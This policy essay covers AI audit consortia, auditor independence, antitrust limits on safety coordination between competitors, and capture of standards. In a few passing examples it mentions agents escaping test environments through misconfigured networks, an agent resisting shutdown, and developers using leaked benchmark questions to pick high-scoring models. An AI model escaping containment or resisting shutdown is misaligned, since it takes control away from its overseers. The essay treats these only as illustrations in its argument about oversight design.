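The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings. Comparisons between the two years suggest that the accuracy bonus helped, but those comparisons were not randomized.

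The state extended the scheme in 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee themselves, and software picks the auditor. Letting plants choose their auditors may therefore be a bigger problem than having plants pay them.

### A common pool for AI auditors

A consortium could copy much of this. Members would pay into a pool, and the consortium would draw auditors at random from an approved list and pay them a fixed fee. At $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, auditing six companies would cost $6 million a year, and having a second auditor repeat a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million. The total, about $7.2 million, is less than a tenth of what the American nuclear operators' inspection body spent in 2007.

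Three differences between textile plants and AI companies would make the scheme less effective. The first is that there are far fewer AI companies, so each would supply a larger share of an auditor's income. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies, in equal shares, would get almost 17% of its income from each. To bring each below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere.

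An alignment audit is also harder to recheck than a sulphur dioxide reading, because nobody knows the right answer. The consortium could get around this by planting faults, such as 20 opted-out conversations in a copy of a dataset, and counting how many the auditor finds. An auditor who found 14 would have a detection rate of about 70%, and the consortium could base part of the fee on that rate.

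Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their emissions most. An AI company that faced no penalty might receive an accurate report and carry on as before. The new system also did not make plants more likely to submit an audit, so better auditing alone would not persuade AI companies to join.

Someone other than the AI companies could pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, large customers or a fund run by a regulator, but don't yet recommend any of them because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if an audit understates the risk.

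### Who should choose the auditor?

| | Company chooses | Consortium chooses | Public body chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor's main worry** | Losing this client | Losing every member at once | Pressure from politicians |
| **Comparing companies** | Difficult, because contracts differ | Easier, with common terms | Easier, with common terms |
| **Technical knowledge** | Good, if the company wants a good auditor | Good, with help from members | Varies between governments |
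| **Right of access** | The company can withdraw it | Lasts while the company is a member | Can have the force of law |

A consortium weakens each company's influence over its auditor, but it could let companies act together against a strict one. An auditor that works for companies directly may lose one client for being strict and keep the others. If a single consortium assigns all the work, members who dislike strict audits could remove that auditor from the list and end its business with all of them. The consortium's members should therefore have no power to remove auditors.

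*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits and audit standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. It also argues that standards that amount to industry practice are particularly open to capture.

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, which would keep revising the rules for how auditors work and consult the public as well as developers. They prefer a permanent board to a fixed standard because models and their uses change quickly. Developers may also learn what a fixed test contains. OpenAI, for instance, secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test made by the research organisation Epoch AI. A company could use such material to choose the version of a model that scores best, even without training on it. Manheim and colleagues also want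 the board to cover the whole development process, not just the finished model. They compare it with the independent bodies in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicine, but acknowledge that companies have sometimes captured drug regulators.

The usual reply is that only the industry has the expertise. This is partly true, because most people who know how to train frontier models work for the companies that do so. Many own shares in those companies, and governments struggle to hire them.

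But governments can build expertise if they pay for it. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, but it has no right to see the models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit one within the previous month. AISI has since tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but the companies still decide whether to give it access.

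Audits should involve the industry's engineers for their expertise, but that is a poor reason to let the engineers' employers choose the auditor. An engineer who has recently left an AI company could advise on a narrow technical question, while someone without shares in the company leads the audit and signs the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest almost the same arrangement, along with waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

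They also recommend a formal accreditation scheme for auditors and a board like the PCAOB to supervise them. The government would have final approval of the board's standards, and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A consortium could then organise and pay for the audits without controlling who was qualified to do them. This seems the best compromise, since it uses the companies' money and knowledge but gives somebody else the power to remove a lenient auditor. It needs a government willing to act, so a consortium that started before the government acted could assign auditors at random and use a selection panel with no members from AI companies.

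### Who audits the leading developers now

Anthropic has published the most detail about its arrangements. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). They use company hardware and workspace and have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

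This is much closer to AAL-2 than to the access most evaluators had a year earlier. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with other organisations. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

Evaluators' right to publish was contentious. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about exposing trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted to approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI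 defended cutting material to protect confidential information. METR may therefore have better terms than less established evaluators.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

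Gyges is right that METR could not stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. But METR could still warn the public, which is very useful if Anthropic keeps its promise about publication. Personal ties are harder to avoid while so few people can do the work, though financial auditors face stricter rules about them. The arrangement's weakest point is that Anthropic can end it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss their supervisors.

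OpenAI has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had earlier published extracts from its contracts with outside testers, and METR used private information from the company when it assessed GPT-5.1 Codex-Max.

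According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 Google DeepMind used outside evaluators but gave fewer details, and Meta and xAI used them less consistently. All the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December. They could make those audits more credible by disclosing the contract terms on access, payment, publication and grounds for dismissal.

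## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

Members of an AI consortium have to agree on rules, auditors and penalties, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. AI companies can probably adopt a common format for their records and a minimum standard for audits. Agreeing to shut out an uncertified rival or hold back their own products would carry a much greater legal risk, even if they did it purely for safety.

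### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because any contract limits what the parties can do and a literal reading would ban most of them. Section 1 covers only agreements, so Anthropic can postpone a model by itself because its tests went badly, but it may break the law if it agrees with OpenAI that both will postpone.

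Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that the agreement exists, the court does not ask whether it did any harm or had a good purpose. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

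Suppose a consortium requires every member to pass a $1 million audit, and a small developer sues. Under the rule of reason, the developer first has to show that the requirement substantially harmed competition, for instance by driving out small companies and leaving customers with fewer choices. Proving its own losses is not enough. The consortium then has to show a benefit to competition, such as letting customers compare rival models. The developer can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule, such as a cheaper audit for smaller models, would achieve the same benefit.

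The law professor Michael Carrier studied 222 rule-of-reason judgments from 1999 to 2009 and found that 97% ended at the first step because the plaintiff failed to show harm to competition. Whether a court applies the rule of reason therefore often decides the case.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, though only the department can bring criminal charges. States can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most cases, and those who win can recover three times their losses.

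### A gas burner without a seal of approval

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a safety certificate that competitors helped control. Radiant made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of rival burners, twice refused to give the burner its seal of approval. Radiant said that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed, and that the association did not use objective tests. The utilities then refused to supply gas to customers who used the burner.

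The lower courts dismissed Radiant's case because it had not shown harm to the public as a whole. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that an agreement to refuse gas was illegal whether or not the public suffered. The Court did not decide whether Radiant's account was true. It objected to the refusal to supply gas and did not rule that competitors may never run a testing laboratory.

The facts would be similar if an AI consortium denied a small developer a certificate and Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed not to host uncertified models.

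The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that such an expulsion is illegal in itself only if the group has market power or controls something that companies need to compete. Otherwise, the rule of reason applies.

An AI consortium's threat to exclude companies works only if they need its certificate, but the more the certificate is worth, the more strictly a court will probably treat competitors who jointly withhold it. Browser makers reduce this legal risk by deciding separately which certificate issuers to trust, and cloud companies should do the same with AI models.

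Fair procedure also matters. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers, without giving the dealers notice or a hearing. The Court held that the exchange's legal power to regulate its members did not excuse this. A private AI body with no government oversight would have an even weaker defence.

### Why safety does not excuse less competition

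The National Society of Professional Engineers used to bar its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The rule of reason allows companies to argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Congress can change the law if competition does make buildings dangerous.

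The argument for a joint AI slowdown is uncomfortably similar, because AI companies say that competition pushes them to release models before they are ready. They may well be right, and the danger may be much greater than that of a badly designed bridge, but the Court made no exception for very large dangers.

Safety rules agreed between competitors can survive antitrust review if they help customers choose. A common audit could show which companies keep their opt-out promises, giving them a reason to compete on privacy. Arguing that the audit encourages competition is a much better defence than arguing that customers would be safer with less of it.

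### What the 2004 Act protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies limited protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason when a qualifying body writes a voluntary standard or checks whether someone meets it. If the body also notifies the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times as much.

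The companies that take part do not get this protection. Suppose a court found that an illegal agreement had cost subscribers $600 million. The consortium could owe $600 million plus legal costs, which it probably could not pay. Its members could owe $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them.

To qualify for protection, a body has to be open to those affected, balance their interests, decide by consensus and offer appeals. A body run only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet these conditions. Even a qualifying body is not protected if it fixes prices or divides up a market.

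AI companies might get similar protection for themselves by registering a joint research project under the older law that the 2004 Act amended. That protection could cover joint work on a better test for deception, but it would not cover an agreement to delay any model that failed the test.

### How to ask the government first

In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on when competitors may work together. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, saying they were out of date. The old guidelines included a "safety zone" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, which would not have helped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because their combined share is far larger. The agencies also used the guidelines to explain how officials would assess a joint project. Companies now have to work that out from court decisions.

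A company can still describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2014 the department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share reports of cyberattacks, which is a useful precedent for sharing reports of AI incidents.

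The department can change its mind after issuing one of these letters. It approved the patent policy of the IEEE, a standards body for engineers, in 2015, then published a much more critical view in 2020. A letter also does not stop anyone else from suing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, so the process need not be slow.

### Conditions for a standard in Europe

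The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more specific. A standard will normally raise no concern if it meets four conditions:

1. Anyone in the market can take part in writing it.
2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with it.
4. Anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the companies then have to assess its effect on competition. The third condition is a problem for a consortium that penalises members who break its rules. The consortium could publish the standard for anyone to use voluntarily and put the penalties in a separate membership contract, which lawyers would still have to assess.

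The guidelines are more flexible about sustainability standards, such as limits on pollution, because participants may agree to be bound by them. Whether AI safety could count as sustainability is untested.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that under European law, nobody could grant the kind of waiver Amodei wants in America. The European Commission can answer a new legal question in an informal guidance letter, but it can't suspend the law.

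### Six possible clauses

The table sorts six clauses that an AI protocol might contain, from the least to the most risky under American law.

| Clause | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **A common log format** | Low | Members can still train and sell what they like |
| **A minimum audit** | Low to moderate | It helps customers compare companies, but the cost could shut out small ones |
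| **Sharing incident reports** | Low to moderate | Reports describe past faults, but may reveal future products |
| **Sharing unreleased capability results** | High | Rivals learn what is coming and may compete less hard |
| **Refusing to deal with uncertified firms** | Very high | A court might treat it as an illegal boycott |
| **An agreed delay in releases** | Very high | It restricts output |

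A log format that only one company's software can produce could raise antitrust problems, so members should make the format free to use. The consortium could charge developers for the minimum audit according to their size and accept any auditor who meets published criteria.

An incident report should explain how the fault happened and how to prevent it. Suppose an agent got out of its test environment through a badly configured network. Other companies need to know about the network settings, but not the agent's planned release date or price.

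Results for unreleased models are more sensitive. If Google learned that OpenAI's next model was barely better than OpenAI's current one, Google might delay its own next release. Customers would then wait longer for a better model, even though the companies had not agreed to delay anything. A court would normally judge the exchange itself under the rule of reason, but it could also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. Members could instead send these results to an auditor or a government tester, who would not pass them on.

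Refusing to deal with an uncertified developer is legally riskier when companies agree to do it together than when one company decides alone. A bank can decide by itself to buy only certified models. But if the consortium's members agree not to supply an uncertified rival with chips or computing power, their conduct comes much closer to what was challenged in *Radiant Burners*. The consortium should publish its certificates and let each customer decide how to use them.

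Agreements to delay work are the hardest to defend. Felstead considers a scheme, proposed by the researchers Alaga and Schuett, in which companies pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk is small if each company decides alone to pause, but considerable if they sign a contract to pause together, because courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal in themselves.

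In another version, each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. Felstead warns that this could also work as a joint restriction on output. Separate contracts are not a reliable defence. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised an illegal agreement among five publishers to raise e-book prices, even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple.

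A rule that members must finish certain tests before release would also delay some products. The rule is easier to defend if the only penalty for releasing a model early is losing its certificate. The company still chooses its own release date, and customers can see that it skipped the tests.

### How to lower the risk

An independent secretariat can prevent members from seeing each other's secrets. Its staff would work for the consortium and would not hold jobs or own shares in any member company. Members would send reports to the secretariat, which would remove prices, release dates and product plans before passing anything on. A lawyer would attend the members' meetings and stop any discussion of those subjects.

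Open membership makes it harder for established companies to use a standard against new ones. Any developer could join on published terms, smaller companies would pay less, and a developer that failed an audit could appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. This would have helped answer Radiant's complaint that rivals controlled the test.

Combining members' figures also helps to hide each company's own. Suppose six companies report 12, 9, 11, 10, 8 and 10 cases in which an agent got out of its test environment, and the secretariat publishes only the total of 60. Each member can subtract its own cases, but can't tell how the rest divide among the other five. But if one company accounted for 50 of the 60, the others could estimate its figure fairly well.

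American agencies once set thresholds for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. The first set of AI figures would pass the 25% test, since its largest share is 20%, but the second would fail. These rules never covered AI incidents, and the agencies withdrew them in 2023, so they are only a rough guide.

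A customer who sees only combined figures can learn that six companies had 60 incidents, but not which company to avoid. The secretariat should therefore publish named results for models already on sale, and combine results only where named ones would reveal future plans.

An agreement to delay releases would be illegal even with these safeguards. An independent secretariat that scheduled members' releases would be carrying out that agreement for them.

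### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei raised the antitrust problem on 12 September 2026, in the essay asking AI companies to pace their progress. Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate talks between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

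AI companies can do a lot of safety work together without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already share warnings. But neither the president nor the Department of Justice could fully protect an agreement to slow AI development from private lawsuits, because only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone.

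The companies seem to have asked for more than a narrow waiver. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means creating barriers that keep competitors out. Republican senator Josh Hawley has also ruled out an exemption, saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

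### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking a federal court in northern California for an injunction and three times their losses.

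*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described strong pressure not to slow down alone.

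The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If the court accepts this reasoning, companies may become reluctant to ask in public whether a safety project is legal.

The plaintiffs face two serious obstacles. They must show an actual agreement, and praising a competitor's essay is not obviously a promise to slow down. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination as an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed, by comparing the models they got with the ones they would have had without the alleged agreement.

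Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing could help either side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. The companies could argue that no slowdown has happened. The plaintiffs could reply that any slowdown would depend on competitors acting together, which is what they object to.

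As Huamani explains, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They are challenging the pace of development, so a common log format or audit is much less exposed to this kind of claim. A ruling on whether the case can go ahead could easily take months, so the companies may have to sign their first audit contracts without one.

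### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an antitrust exemption in July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill's text goes much further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let two or more companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

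The risks include theft by hostile countries, help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight. Companies planning a joint delay would first have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall. The bill exempts the notices from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a product. By contrast, the government publishes the notices that standards bodies file under the 2004 Act.

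The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list limits only the protection for sharing information. The protection for agreed delays has no similar limit, so companies might argue that it covers a joint refusal to deploy a rival's model. They would still have to prove their purpose, but extending the list to delays would be safer.

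The exemption for delays became broader during drafting. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for delay. The Senate version expressly lets them "enter into agreements".

The bill would exempt some of an AI consortium's alignment work but not most of its data rules. A rule against training on opted-out conversations protects privacy, which is not one of the listed risks. Information about an agent that resists shutdown would fit those risks better.

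The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 July, and a matching House bill, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* and *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

### Is an exemption necessary?

Supporters of the bill argue that fear of antitrust law makes the race between AI companies worse. Just Security, a law and policy website, calls this fear a central reason developers do not work together to reduce risks or give themselves enough time to check new models. Even an unfounded fear can have this effect if a company's lawyers tell its engineers not to attend a meeting.

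*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Hanley and Rao are right to be suspicious, since the companies asking for permission to compete less would profit from it, but a selfish motive does not show that the dangers are imaginary.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all. The panel isn't a representative poll, but it is striking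 that experts consulted by a business lobby showed so little interest in an exemption.

Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to work together than the debate about a waiver suggests.

The experts' answer is convincing for audits. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a common log format or a minimum audit, and companies can explain how both help customers. Guidance would reassure the companies' lawyers but would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

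An agreed slowdown is harder, because guidance cannot make an illegal agreement legal. If a joint delay is ever necessary, a law that orders every developer to pause would be better than an exemption that lets a few of them decide. It would bind companies outside the group, and elected officials would be responsible for it. But Congress might take months to respond to a danger engineers have just discovered. A narrow exemption for emergencies, with government approval and a limit of a few weeks, would be easier to justify than the Banks–Schiff bill.

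Members of an audit consortium could ask the Department of Justice now for a business review letter covering their records, audits and incident reports, and leave joint delays out of the agreement.

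## How a standard can be captured by the companies that write it

An AI standard could pass every antitrust test and still be captured by the companies that write it. It may be too weak to change what they do, or so costly or narrow that it shuts out their rivals.

A consortium might write a standard for the promise not to train on opted-out conversations. A weak standard would require only "reasonable efforts" to remove those conversations, which almost any company could claim to have made. A narrow one would require a logging system that only the consortium's founders own. A standard that required thousands of pages of paperwork but no search of the training data would have both faults, because small companies could not afford to comply and large ones could pass while breaking the promise.

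Companies can capture a standard without bribing anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that rules tend over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because those industries have more resources than the public and more reason to use them. Suppose a loophole is worth $100 million to each of three companies and costs 100 million users $5 each. The users lose $500 million and the companies gain only $300 million, but no user will spend a week in committee meetings to save $5.

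### A warning about a rival's boiler device

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes for boilers. The codes are advisory, but many laws and regulations incorporate them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court considered how one manufacturer had used a code against another.

Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. It had won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* describes as the longtime market leader. James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the part of the code covering these devices.

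James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to ASME, asking whether a device with a feature like one of Hydrolevel's met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. An ASME employee signed it and sent it on the society's stationery as an "unofficial response". The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

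Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers stayed wary even after the responsible committee replied. Hydrolevel sued after James's part in drafting the original letter became public. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for actions it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

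ASME let one person interpret its code in the society's name, without finding out why McDonnell & Miller was asking or giving Hydrolevel a chance to respond. The code itself did not change. Listing committee members' employers probably would not have been enough, because it would not have revealed James's part in the letter.

An AI consortium would often be asked how to interpret its standard, because words like "training" are hard to define. A founding member might ask whether a model that keeps learning from customers' corrections counts as "a fixed version", knowing that a new rival's product works that way. People with no ties to either company should answer after hearing from the rival, and the consortium should publish the answer. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), the rulebook of an American consortium for radon standards, has separate clauses for interpretations,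 objections and appeals.

### The meeting that steel companies packed

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. According to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, the association had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, firefighters, insurers and government officials.

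The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes, known as conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code allow it too. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies and sales agents to defeat the proposal. They recruited about 230 new members solely to vote against it. The proposal lost 394 to 390, and the association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal.

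Indian Head sued. Allied argued that American law protects companies from antitrust claims when they lobby the government, and that this protection should extend to influencing a code that so many governments adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body and some of its members would profit from restricting competition. The Court added that following the association's rules did not make Allied's conduct lawful, because the rules had to include safeguards against bias by members with a financial interest.

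The association let people join just before a meeting and outvote its own experts. A waiting period for new members and a cap on each industry's votes would have made the steel companies' plan much harder to carry out. An AI consortium open to everyone would need similar rules, or a large developer could pay 200 consultants to join.

The ruling also matters if governments adopt the consortium's rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that voluntary standards can become binding when regulations refer to them. AI companies that rigged a vote could not escape antitrust claims just because governments usually adopt the result.

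Hydrolevel and Indian Head had lost sales and knew why, so they had good reason to sue. Standards that are too weak rarely produce such a plaintiff. When chemical companies could meet a waste-reduction rule by using less office paper, no competitor lost business as a result, and the plants' neighbours may never have heard of the rule.

### What a $5 million audit costs

A rule can shut out small companies even if it treats everyone the same. Suppose every developer, whatever its size, has to pay $5 million for an audit.

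| Developer's yearly revenue | Audit's share of revenue |
|---|---|
| **$10 billion** | 0.05% |
| **$1 billion** | 0.5% |
| **$100 million** | 5% |
| **$20 million** | 25% |

If each developer normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the largest earns $1 billion, and a $5 million audit would take only 0.5% of that. The smallest earns $2 million, so the same audit would turn its profit into a $3 million loss. The largest developer could even gain if the audit kept out a rival that would have taken 1% of its sales. That would save the developer about $10 million in profit, twice what it paid for the audit.

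The price of an audit therefore matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a basic audit is $300,000, which would be 1.5% of the smallest developer's revenue.

One remedy is to exempt smaller developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that American law require outside testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks.

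A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but computing power is a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may be more capable than its training budget suggests. Such a threshold also makes little sense for data rules, since a small chatbot company can break its opt-out promise as easily as a large one. For that promise, the consortium could instead exempt companies with few users.

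Another remedy is to have members pay into the common audit pool in proportion to their revenue. For example, a consortium might have two developers with revenue of $10 billion each and eight with $20 million each. Ten audits at $5 million each would cost $50 million, or about 0.25% of the members' combined revenue. At that rate, each small developer would owe about $50,000 and each large one about $24.8 million. The large developers would probably want more control in return for paying nearly all of the cost. The consortium should refuse, because that control would give them another way to capture the standard.

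### Rules for models that anyone can download

Other rules could burden developers because of how they release their models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor how people use those copies or recall them. A rule that developers must monitor every user, or withdraw a faulty model within 24 hours, would effectively ban publishing weights.

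Such a rule might be justified, since a dangerous model is much worse if nobody can switch it off. But it would also help companies that keep their best models on their own computers and sell access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that critics already fear the planned standards body could leave out open-source developers.

The consortium could instead name the harm and let developers choose how to prevent it. Under a rule that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon, a company selling access could use filters to block such requests. A developer that published weights could leave the dangerous material out of the training data, and the auditor would test the model after trying to remove its safeguards. This test is harder to pass than a test of the filters, but the difference is justified because users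 who download a model can remove its safeguards too.

Supporters of open weights have their own interests. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes an open letter whose early signers included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open-weight models, so it profits when more people run them.

In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, the opposite of a ban on publishing them. Gold thinks this would slow the race down, but acknowledges that it would require a real sacrifice from Amodei. People can defend either rule as a way to make AI safer, but the two rules would burden different companies.

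### Do the leading companies' proposals protect them?

Aidan Gomez bases his "cartel" accusation on two historical cases in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. In 1975 the SEC chose three credit-rating agencies whose ratings would count under its rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies were paid by the companies whose debt they rated, and they later gave top grades to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second case is a 1985 European antitrust exemption that let carmakers control who sold and serviced their cars. The carmakers had argued that cars were too complex and dangerous to leave to just anyone.

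The rating agencies suffered from both kinds of capture, which makes them a good warning for a body that plans to certify AI auditors. The SEC's approach kept competitors out but failed to ensure honest ratings. The planned Standards Authority could avoid part of this problem by publishing its criteria and accepting every auditor who met them.

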